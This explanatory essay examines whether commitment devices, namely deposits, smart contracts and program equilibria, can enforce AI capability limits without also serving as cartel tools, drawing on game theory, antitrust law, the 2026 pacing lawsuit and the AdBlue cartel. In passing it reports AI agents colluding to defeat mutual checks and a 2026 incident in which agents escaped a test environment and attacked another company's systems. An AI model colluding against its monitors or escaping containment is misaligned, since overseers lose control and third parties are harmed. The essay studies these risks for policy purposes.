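# Commitment devices limited to safety: can a mechanism enforce capability limits without also enforcing prices, output or market shares?

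## What a commitment device is, and why the same one can serve safety or a cartel

A commitment device penalizes breaking a promise or makes it impossible, so that others can rely on the promise. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote about it in 1956 and 1960. Examples from ordinary commerce include a money-back guarantee, an agent with irreversible instructions, and a shop's printed pledge to match any competitor's price. Rivals can also use such devices to make agreements with each other. Under the 2026 proposals for AI developers to slow down together, each developer would have to trust its rivals not to race on in private. A device that took a large sum from any company that broke an agreement would reduce the need for such trust, whether the agreement limited AI capabilities or fixed a price.

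Whether anyone can build a commitment device that serves only safety depends on how its parts work and on what kind of promise it enforces. A safety term is a clause meant to reduce danger to people outside the agreement. The main example is a capability limit, which bars or delays AI systems above a stated level of ability, or above a stated amount of some input such as the computing power used in training. A market term is a clause that fixes prices, restricts output, or divides customers or territories among competitors. Both kinds of clause affect people who never signed the agreement, such as customers and the general public.

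The smart contract is the commitment device that lawyers and economists have discussed most. It is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no single owner) that holds assets and moves them automatically when coded conditions are met. Two firms can each pay a deposit into such a program and lose control of the money until the code releases it. The program has no access to the outside world, so it needs an oracle, a source that feeds it facts, such as a price feed, a sensor or an auditor who posts a result. The trigger is the event or decision that makes the device impose its penalty, such as the auditor's report that a firm has exceeded the limit. An AI system that arbitrates between developers, or a lock in the chips they train on, would also need a rule, a source of facts, a trigger and a penalty.

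### One payoff table, read twice

Take two firms that each choose between holding back and defecting. The payoffs stand for profit, or for whatever else the firms care about.

| Firm A | Firm B | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | As a safety race | As a price war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 3 | 3 | Neither trains a system above the limit | Both charge the agreed high price |
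| defects | holds back | 4 | 0 | A trains the stronger system and takes B's customers | A undercuts and takes B's customers |
| holds back | defects | 0 | 4 | B trains the stronger system and takes A's customers | B undercuts and takes A's customers |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1 | Both race and neither gains a lead | Both sell close to cost |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who each act in their own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting (4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects), and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

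Now suppose each firm puts a deposit *d* into a device and loses it on verified defection. If the other firm holds back, defecting pays 4 − *d* and holding back pays 3. If the other firm defects, defecting pays 1 − *d* and holding back pays 0. Any deposit above 1 therefore makes holding back the better choice whatever the other firm does. The threshold is the same whether the device destroys a forfeited deposit or gives it to the other firm. If the device makes mistakes, the deposit must be larger. When it catches a defector with probability *q* and wrongly punishes a firm that held back with probability *f*, a firm that cares about its average payoff holds back only if (*q* − *f*) × *d* is above 1. For example, a device that catches half of all defectors and punishes one in ten firms that hold back needs a deposit above 2.5.

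This arithmetic is the same for the safety race and the price war. The device consists of a rule, a measurement and a penalty, which can have the same form in both cases. The cases differ in how they affect outsiders, since the public is safer when two developers stay below a dangerous level of capability, but customers pay the high price that two sellers keep to. A third number in every row could show the outsiders' payoff, and its sign would flip between the two cases. But the firms' choices don't depend on that number, so a device that works only on those choices doesn't need it.

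Real safety races and price wars are less alike than they appear in the table. A developer that expects to be among the victims of its own accident has a private reason to hold back, while a firm in a price war does not. But we can't rely much on this difference, because the developers that most need a binding promise are presumably the ones that discount the danger, and for them the payoffs look much like those above.

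### How much such a device can enforce

A deposit is one commitment device, applied to one payoff table. In general, commitment devices can enforce nearly any outcome in which each party does at least as well as it could alone.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read. Suppose that each player, instead of choosing a move, hands in a program that will choose it. In the paper's example, the players are two programmers deciding whether to open their disk space to public use. If both hand in the same program, which cooperates when the other player's program has the same text as its own and defects otherwise, both cooperate. A player who hands in a program with any other text makes the other program defect, and so gets at most 1 instead of 3. Neither player can gain by changing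 programs, so the pair is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The players therefore cooperate even though they play the game only once.

The general version also depends on the most a player can guarantee itself when all the others are trying to hold it down. In the table above that is 1, because a firm that defects gets at least 1 and the other firm can hold it to 1 by defecting too. The general program contains the agreed outcome and a punishment for each player. If all the programs' texts match, every player carries out its part of the agreed outcome. If one player's text differs, the others hold that player to the amount it could have guaranteed itself. No player can then gain by deviating, as long as the agreed outcome gives it at least that amount.

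The condition excludes very few deals. In one lopsided deal, B always holds back and A may defect half the time, so A averages 3.5 and B averages 1.5. B has little reason to like this, but 1.5 is more than 1, so the right pair of programs will hold both firms to it. Such a deal could be a cartel quota that favours the bigger member, or an exemption for the leading developer in a safety agreement. The condition also allows deals that harm outsiders, because it concerns only what the parties themselves receive.

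With Tennenholtz's programs, players can reach only outcomes in which each randomises separately. Kalai and colleagues added joint lotteries, which neither party can rig, and showed that for any finite two-player game there is a single set of devices whose equilibria cover every outcome that gives each player at least what it can secure alone. In one of their example games, players who share equally get at most 3⅛ each with programs, but 5 each with devices that use a joint lottery. The commitments are also voluntary, since either player may play the original game without a device.

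In the model by Kalai and colleagues, each device must respond to the other party's device, not to the action it produces. To show what goes wrong otherwise, they describe two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and a promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, so somebody has to check them before they run. Kalai and colleagues give that job to the newspaper or some other legal entity. Even the abstract theory therefore includes a gatekeeper who rejects some terms, though only incoherent ones.

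The shops are a deliberate example, because a cartel is close to being the textbook case for the theory of conditional commitment. Kalai and colleagues work through price competition as their first application, before a divorce settlement. They also cite work from 1986 on markets with few sellers, in which a clause promising to match competitors' prices makes the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, even though the clause looks to shoppers like a favour.

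These results assume that the parties can read each other's programs in full, that they know the payoffs, and that the programs always finish running, all of which would be hard to guarantee in a real device. Tennenholtz's version also requires a shared programming language and an exact comparison of program texts, which makes the equilibrium brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one program in C++ and another in Python, which will defect against each other whatever their owners intended. Several of these assumptions can be relaxed. One kind of program searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, despite the apparent circularity. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*,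 Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) studied programs that simulate the opponent instead, and found that these reach a wide range of outcomes but match Tennenholtz's full result only if the players share a source of randomness. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* sets out conditions under which parties with private information can still reach efficient deals, using devices that reveal it conditionally.

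The assumption that the program's output is carried out is harder to relax. Smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain can inspect one another, and *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) cites them as a setting where program equilibrium is becoming relevant. But a smart contract controls only the assets inside it, so it can't stop a training run or change a price. To affect anything beyond its own ledger, it needs the cruder arrangement of a deposit, an oracle and a trigger, and the theorems then give an upper bound on what the device might enforce.

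In 2004, Tennenholtz presented mutual play in the prisoner's dilemma as cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same outcome in the same game to represent collusion, because it studies AI agents that are supposed to check one another and that do well by defeating the purpose of the check. The paper also treats transparency as something a designer controls, by deciding how much each program learns about its opponent. In its experiments, more transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged in a model where strategies spread when they earn more. This evidence is modest, since it comes from small sets of programs playing one game, but it suggests that a designer who limits what the parties can observe also limits what they can hold each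 other to.

### Courts enforce some promises and refuse others

Contract law is a much older commitment device, and whether it enforces an agreement has always depended on the agreement's purpose. Courts uphold leases, loans and supply agreements and make breach expensive, but they don't do this for cartels. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, makes contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" illegal. In the European Union, Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Colluders therefore can't enforce their deal in court even if they write it down, as the competition-law scholar Thibault Schrepel notes in a talk transcribed in the Network Law Review.

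This amounts to a form of purpose limitation, the rule that something granted for a stated purpose may not be used for another. The state enforces private promises, except those that harm competition. It can tell the two apart because a judge hears evidence about an agreement's effects on people who didn't sign it, and the payoff table leaves those effects out.

Cartel members can't enforce their agreement in court, so they have to police one another, and competition authorities try to make that harder. Their main tool is leniency, under which a member that confesses and hands over evidence escapes some or all of its fine. The US Department of Justice introduced such a programme in 1978 and the European Commission in 1996. Leniency is meant to put cartel members in a prisoner's dilemma, where reporting the others is always the safer move.

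Schrepel (2019), in *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, argues that smart contracts can bind the members of a cartel, which is otherwise unstable because nobody can hold them to the agreement. The contract needs no court, and because it executes itself, the payment goes through even if the bargain is illegal. One of his scenarios is nearly the same as the deposit worked out above: four companies each send ten tokens to a smart contract, which redistributes them according to how each company behaves and makes those that deviate pay in more. In another, five companies divide a market and use smart contracts to check that nobody sells in a territory allotted to someone else. In a third, a company that sells at 20% below the agreed price for more than a week automatically loses its access. Schrepel adds that blockchains make members' conduct easier for one another to see but harder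 for outsiders, because an authority that inspects the ledger finds only transfers between pseudonyms and can't tell what they were for.

How much automatic punishment would help cartels depends on how often they now fail from within, and Schrepel's figures on this are hard to reconcile. He reports that only 12% of cartels end by themselves, mostly over internal disagreements, but elsewhere says that about half end because of internal conflict. He cites the same 2006 survey of the cartel literature for both figures. If the lower one is closer to the truth, cheating is a smaller problem for cartels than the theory suggests, and automatic punishment would add less. The cartels he describes are also hypothetical. He says in the talk that companies "most certainly are" colluding with blockchains, and he may well be right, but he gives no example there.

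He expects more cartels and more profitable ones, but not necessarily longer-lived ones, because the features that hold a cartel together can also end it quickly. A smart contract can eject a member when its sales jump, or let the others leave at the first sign of cheating, and the whole agreement may collapse once one member is out. Code is also inflexible. When market conditions change unexpectedly, the cartel either breaks down or goes back to entering information by hand, which makes its members depend on each other's good faith again. Oracles are another weak point, because whoever controls the source of facts can manipulate it. Using a network of several oracles reduces that risk but makes the system more complicated.

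A safety device would have all of these weaknesses too. A capability limit written in code will have to apply to systems its drafters did not foresee, and a developer that supplies the measurements of its own models controls the oracle. If anything, the cartel's task is easier, because retail prices are public, whereas deciding whether an AI system is dangerous takes tests that experts argue about. Nothing in the technology prevents automatic enforcement from suiting the harmful use better than the one its advocates want.

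### Who has warned about this, and what they conclude

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation between AI systems, covers this problem in its online course. *Back-fire Risks*, a part of that course, classes the abilities to make credible commitments and to punish as dual-use, meaning that they serve harmful ends as readily as good ones. Commitments can solve a prisoner's dilemma and punishment upholds social norms, but the same abilities can equally support threats, extortion and coercion. The course adds that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. It advises developing protective technologies first where possible, delaying those that add risk, and consulting safety-minded colleagues before publishing anything doubtful, since publication is often irreversible. It concedes that this is difficult, because it is hard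 to identify the protective technology before the harm has appeared.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, leans more towards building confidential coordination tools, though it says they could make abuses such as price-setting, crime rings and coup plots easier. It expects that speeding up some versions would do more good than harm, partly because better coordination would help the rest of society act against those abuses. That judgement depends on the exact design, and Forethought says it isn't yet confident which designs are good.

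The foundation is right that no technical line separates a safety agreement from a cartel, if "technical" refers to the strategic structure, because the payoff table is the same for both. But courts do distinguish cartels from lawful agreements, imperfectly and after long argument, using facts about markets and outsiders that no payoff table contains. The open question is how much of that distinction a designer can build in advance into a device that applies penalties without a judge.

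Kalai and colleagues suggested that it might be desirable to build "partial commitment spaces", sets of devices that can reach only some outcomes, such as the efficient or the fair ones. That filter would not exclude cartels, because it sorts outcomes by what the parties receive, and a cartel that splits its profits evenly is both fair and efficient from its members' point of view. A filter that works has to restrict something other than payoffs, and it could apply to four parts of a device. The language in which the parties write their terms might have no words for a price or a territory. The measurements might never include sales. The penalty might be of a kind that does little for a cartel, although a party can also threaten to end one agreement to enforce another, which is known as linkage. The amendment procedure might prevent a device that began with safety terms from later acquiring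 market terms. Which of these can a designer restrict so that the device still enforces a capability limit but is of no use for fixing a price?

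## Writing a safety limit that is not also a limit on output

Capability is a large part of what AI developers sell. If rivals agree not to train systems above some level, their customers get a worse product than competition would have given them, or wait longer for the better one. An objection to any device meant to enforce safety terms but refuse market terms is therefore that a capability limit already restricts quality and innovation, so the two kinds of terms may be inseparable.

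Competition law gives the objection some support. The EU treaty's article against cartels lists agreements to limit technical development alongside agreements to limit production. In the US, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement, in which developers jointly slow the growth of their models' capabilities, as a restriction of output. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the US competition agencies that the main question about any collaboration between rivals is whether it is likely to hurt consumers. It listed suppressing innovation among the possible harms, along with price coordination.

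The objection is right about every limit that binds. A limit improves safety only if it changes someone's plans, and that change usually takes something from customers. But limits differ a lot in what customers lose and for how long.

### A cap that produces the monopoly price

Suppose two firms sell identical access to AI models. The market price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total serving capacity (the computing power that answers customers' requests) they offer, and costs are zero. Each firm picks its quantity, taking the other's as given. If one firm sells *q*, the other earns the most by selling (100 − *q*)/2. Both firms do this only when each sells 33.3. The price is then also 33.3, and each firm earns 1,111.

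Now the firms sign a "safety" agreement under which neither will run more than 25 units of serving capacity, because many copies of a model running at once are hard to supervise. That concern has some basis. Holland & Knight recount that in July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. With both firms at the cap, total capacity is 50, the price is 50 and each firm earns 1,250. A monopolist would choose the same total and price, so the firms have reached the monopoly outcome without agreeing on a price. Their customers' surplus (what they would have been willing to pay, minus what they do pay) falls from 2,222 to 1,250.

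Each firm can still gain by cheating. If the other stays at 25, a firm earns the most by selling 37.5, which raises its profit from 1,250 to 1,406. A deposit of just over 156, forfeited on any breach, makes cheating unprofitable, and the device that holds the deposit only has to count servers.

Any common cap between 16.7 and 33.3 units, not just one at the monopoly quantity, earns both firms more than competition does. A higher cap doesn't bind, and a lower one leaves them with less profit than competition. Two firms that accept a cap of 10 units, and so earn 800 each, are probably not doing it for the profit. But a reviewer can't conclude that firms accepting a cap of 25 are doing it for the profit, since they may be sincere about safety and the cap may just happen to be profitable.

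A cap on the size of a single training run, by contrast, lets each firm serve as many customers as it likes, so today's price stays at 33.3. But the cap may slow improvement, which can also suit the firms. Suppose a firm can spend 600 on a larger training run that adds 20 to what customers will pay for each unit of its service.

| | Profit to each firm, after training costs | Customers' surplus |
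|---|---|---|
| Neither firm trains the larger model | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| Both firms train it | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| Only one firm trains it | 1,578 for the firm that trains, 711 for the other | 2,689 |

Each firm does better by training whatever the other does, so without an agreement both train and end up poorer than if neither had. A cap that rules out the larger run gives each firm 111 more and leaves customers 978 worse off for as long as it lasts. The cap then works as a cartel that restricts improvement instead of fixing prices. The firms gain from it only when training is expensive relative to what it brings in (here, when a run costs between 489 and 889), and below that range they would lose from it. Real training runs are expensive enough that we shouldn't assume they fall in that lower, harmless range.

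The two caps still differ. The cap on serving capacity raises the price at once, and no amount of safety work removes the reason for it. The cap on training leaves customers with their current product and price, and the harm depends on how long the delay lasts and what it achieves. If the larger model would have been dangerous, people outside the market may gain far more than 978 from the delay. A drafter can therefore try to write terms that delay only what is dangerous, and only until the danger has been dealt with.

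### The market content of four kinds of term

Proposals for capability limits take several forms, and these vary in how much they settle about the market along the way.

| Form of the term | Example | What it settles besides the hazard | How a cartel could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-by-firm quotas | A may run 50% of the total computing power, B 30% and C 20% | Relative size, and so roughly market share | As its quota table, with no changes |
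| Common release dates | Nobody releases a new generation before 1 June | When firms compete on new products | To keep selling old models without fear of a rival's launch |
| Uniform compute caps | No training run above a fixed number of operations | The pace of improvement, and sometimes the ranking of firms | To save the cost of a race and protect models already built |
| Checkpoints | If a model has capability X, the developer must put safeguards Y in place before going on | Delay and cost for firms that reach X | By setting X so low, or Y so high, that everyone stops |

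Quotas that name the parties have good precedent in arms control. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that the Washington Naval Treaty listed by name the ships that each power had to scrap. But companies, unlike navies, sell to customers, so a list of how much each company may run divides the market, even if the agreement's stated purpose is safety.

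The same draft treaty includes a uniform cap. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. They would have to report runs above 10²² in advance, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The drafters call their numbers guesses. The cap does not concern how many customers a developer serves, so it is closer to the training cap above than to the 25-unit one. But a 15-member council could allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote, and the draft mentions self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates. With each exception, the council would decide which industry gets better models, so a cap that starts out uniform can come to affect markets through its exemptions.

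A uniform cap can also preserve the lead of a company that trained a large model before the cap took effect. That company may get to keep its model, while the cap stops a newcomer from training an equally large one, even though the same rule applies to both.

Checkpoints interfere least with the market of the four, mainly because they leave each firm in control of its own timing. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate would have to satisfy alignment certifications (evidence that it behaves as its developers intend) before further development or deployment. A developer that builds the safeguards sooner can proceed sooner, so firms still compete, partly over safety. The weakness is that someone must decide whether a safeguard is good enough, and if that person answers to the developer's rivals, the checkpoint gives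 those rivals a veto over the developer's next product.

### Drafting tests, and what gets past them

A reviewer could put a proposed term through a few tests before the device accepts it, and a program could run some of them.

The term should be uniform across firms, naming no company and applying the same threshold to all of them. A program can easily check this, and the test catches firm-specific quotas and private exemptions. However, the 25-unit cap passes, because a cartel can set the same limit for every member.

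The uniformity test may also reject terms that help competition. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports a post on X in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said his company tries to make proposals that slow the leading firms and favour smaller ones. According to a copy of the post kept by the newsletter The Code, Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow the best models without constraining developers that are catching up. A drafter can make that rule formally uniform by applying it to models instead of companies ("any model above level X"). Whether it would then help challengers is disputed. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the burdens of regulation would strangle new companies because only established players can afford them. An exemption for small developers answers part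 of that argument, but a growing company would still face the full cost at about the time it became a serious rival.

**Is the term tied to a measured hazard?** To pass, a term must name a dangerous ability and a way to test for it. A calendar date fails, and so does a cap on servers unless somebody can show that the risk depends on the number of servers. But good measurements may not exist. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, meaning the level of the most advanced systems. Limits on inputs such as computing power are easier to check, but they are only a proxy for danger, and Amodei concedes that they may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. So the terms that are easiest to verify tend to be the ones that most resemble output caps. The test also misses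 pretexts, because a cartel can pick a real, well-measured hazard and set the threshold where it suits its members.

**Does the term leave out customers and prices?** A program could reject any term that contains a price, a sales figure, a customer or a territory. This test is useful and easy to run, but the 25-unit cap passes it, as would any other market term that works through capacity or timing. The test also rejects some sensible safety terms. For example, if developers agree that only vetted security teams may use a model that is good at hacking, the term names a class of customers for reasons unrelated to dividing the market.

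**Does the term lapse once the safeguard is met?** The 25-unit cap fails this test because no safeguard would lift it. The term should lapse separately for each firm. If it ends only when every party has met the safeguard, the slowest developer decides when its rivals may proceed and has an incentive to delay. A clause can also pass this test as written but never lapse in practice, because nobody can meet the standard or because the only accredited tester has a year-long waiting list.

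A determined cartel could pass all four tests. Its members could set the checkpoint at an ability that everyone's next model will have and define the safeguard as a certificate that takes six months to issue. They would then have a common release date, worded as a safety measure. The tests make this harder, because the members would have to find a real hazard and a safeguard that looks related to it, and let any firm that got its certificate early proceed. But somebody with technical evidence still has to judge whether the safeguard is proportionate to the hazard, and a program that reads only the text of the clause can't do that.

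### The pacing proposal of 2026 and the lawsuit against it

These distinctions became a current legal issue in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do.

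Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei writes that some of the coordination between companies is "legally challenging, and will require government support", and Holland & Knight quote a footnote in which he specifies government mediation or antitrust waivers. They also report that he suggested limits on training compute, the nature of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

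Judged by the drafting tests, the proposal mixes two kinds of term. Amodei describes pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and says it doesn't mean halting training. That is close to a checkpoint. A limit on the rate of progress itself is different, because it isn't tied to a particular hazard and no safeguard would lift it.

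The request for legal protection also concerned the pace of development. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes it as a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on that pace. He notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

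Four consumers sued on 18 September, six days after the essay appeared. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a proposed class action in the federal court for the Northern District of California, they allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages and an injunction. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim that a slowdown harms them by reducing the value of paid AI subscriptions. Customers bear the same loss in the training example above, where the price stays the same and the better product doesn't arrive.

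Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, its policy head, acknowledged that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

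Endorsing an idea in public is not the same as agreeing on a limit, and the plaintiffs will presumably have to show that the companies did more than endorse one. The court has not yet decided whether they did. The latest reported development is from 16 November, when *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. That ruling concerns who defends the case together and doesn't decide whether a pacing agreement is legal. Even at this stage, the suit gives developers a reason not to ask in public whether a safety term is lawful, which is unfortunate for anyone who wants such terms reviewed before they take effect.

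The state could avoid this problem by imposing the limit itself. Section 1 covers agreements between firms, and a firm that obeys a statute hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. Amodei's first essay, as quoted in The American Conservative, called regulation of all the leading US developers the most effective method of pacing because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing. Anthropic is already running a 14-day version of the speed limit internally, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). A company that slows only itself also has no agreement to defend, but it has no assurance that anyone else will slow down.

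### Whether safety can justify the restriction

US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare restrictions of output, as illegal *per se*, without asking about their actual effects. They judge the rest under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight consider the choice between these two approaches decisive for pacing agreements, and think a safety justification is unlikely to save one that a court treats as illegal *per se*. They add that an agreement to slow capability development together looks much worse to a court than an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

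The rule of reason may help less than it seems to, because of the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would endanger the public by tempting engineers to do cheap and careless work. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that defendants cannot use the rule of reason to argue that competition itself is unreasonable, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The Court added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

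This is a problem for capability limits, because the usual case for them is that competition between developers is dangerous. A developer can't easily distinguish the engineers' case by saying that AI threatens people who never bought it, since a collapsing bridge also threatens people who never paid for it. But the Court accepted that professional rules may be lawful if they regulate and promote competition, so a developer could argue more narrowly that a checkpoint gives customers assurance they couldn't otherwise get and leaves firms to compete on everything else. That argument works much better for a checkpoint that each firm can pass in its own time than for a joint limit on pace.

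Current and former officials have been sceptical of a special exemption. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, collects their statements. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the companies from new competitors. Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law can accommodate coordination on safety, and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the same division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

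In these statements, officials seem comfortable mostly with exchanging technical information. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which covered such things as threat signatures and defensive measures. The Mondaq analysis doubts that this model settles anything about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates, which a capability limit would govern. In the statements it collects, none of the four officials says that competitors may agree on such a limit.

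Commentators outside government disagree less about an exemption than about what should replace it. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the request for an exemption a ruse. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, proposes that the agencies issue guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. One contributor noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, partly because *Professional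 Engineers* arguably rules it out and partly because the agencies lack the expertise.

Guidance would help someone designing a commitment device, because it would give a reviewer a list of permitted terms. But its protection is limited because it doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, and private plaintiffs brought the *Buist* case.

### How German carmakers turned a technical standard into a cartel

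The closest precedent for a safety-related technical agreement that went wrong comes from Europe. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting it with AdBlue, a urea solution that breaks down harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue generally makes the exhaust cleaner but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

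Some of this cooperation was lawful and useful. In its decision of July 2021, the European Commission did not object to the companies standardising the AdBlue tank's filler neck, discussing quality standards for AdBlue or developing dosing software together. But between 2009 and 2014 the companies also agreed on tank sizes, the distances cars would travel between refills and the average amount of AdBlue they would use. Each company then knew that its rivals would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required, although the technology was available.

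The Commission found that this restricted competition by object, so it didn't have to prove any effect on the market. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing, so it reduced the fines by 20%.

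The carmakers' terms would have done well on several of the drafting tests. They dealt with litres and kilometres, named no customers or prices, and concerned a pollutant that anyone with the right equipment can measure. But they created a cartel because they capped how much protection each company would offer. The same thing could happen at an AI checkpoint if developers agreed on safeguards Y and understood that nobody would go beyond them, perhaps because stronger safeguards make a model slower or more expensive to run. A drafter can guard against this by writing every safeguard as a minimum and stating that any party may exceed it without notifying the others. Such a clause would not have stopped the carmakers' engineers from reaching a quiet understanding in a meeting, but it would have kept the device from penalising a company that fitted a bigger tank.

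## Restricting the terms the device will accept

The drafting tests apply to clauses already written. A designer could instead limit what the parties can write. The device would accept only terms in a small language, or only approved templates with the blanks filled in.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest that future AI agents able to develop AI could commit not to exceed certain capability thresholds without enough safeguards, as long as others do the same. A device limited to safety would need to hold this kind of term. They expect software devices such as smart contracts to be the more fruitful option in the short term, but warn that better cooperation between agents could harm anyone outside the group. An ordinary smart contract doesn't protect outsiders, because its language can express almost any bargain.

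### What one program can check about another

Ethereum's contract language is general-purpose, so a programmer can write almost any calculation in it. If a device allows contracts this general, no screening program can reject every contract that punishes price cuts and accept all the others. This follows from Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, which says that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour (unless all programs have that behaviour or none do).

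For example, a contract could first run another program, M, and then fine any firm that charges less than 50. The contract punishes price cuts only if M finishes. To classify it correctly, the screener has to determine whether M finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every M.

Under the theorem, a screener can still judge many contracts correctly and reject any it can't decide. Real tools work within such limits. *Bitcoin Trace-Net* (2020) notes that tools that analyse Ethereum contract code can't guarantee the absence of bugs, although one of them can decide certain properties for a fragment of the language. Screening for cartel clauses would be harder than looking for bugs, because a cartel's programmer would hide the clause on purpose.

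Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, so it doesn't rule out comparing their texts, which is easy. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, point out that a smart contract that pressures someone into adopting contract X only has to check for exactly X, without recognising every contract that behaves like it. A device can likewise check contracts against a list of approved texts. If the contract language has no open-ended loops and each blank takes one of a few values, a checker can also go through every possible contract.

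Finance already has small languages for writing contracts. *Transforming Commercial Contracts through Computable Contracting* (2020) credits work by Peyton Jones and colleagues in 2000 with helping to start them. One such language, Findel, describes derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on the price of something else. Nobody can modify a Findel derivative once it is on the blockchain, so mistakes are expensive. In *Certifying Findel Derivatives for Blockchain*, Arusoaie (2020) listed properties that rule out problems such as lost money and uncorrectable bugs, and proved them for examples of futures, swaps and options. A person guides the proofs, and the software then produces certificates for them. *Certified Compilation of Financial Contracts* (2021) builds on a similar language, using the proof-checking program Coq, and adds templates that become contracts when someone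 fills in the variables.

These proofs would be just as useful to a cartel. A firm's promise to pay its rivals whenever its own price falls below 50 is a kind of option on that price, so a small language for derivatives could probably express it, given a feed of the price. The cartel's members could then rely on the proofs that the contract won't lose their money. A small language is easier to check, but whether it excludes price-fixing depends on which terms it can express.

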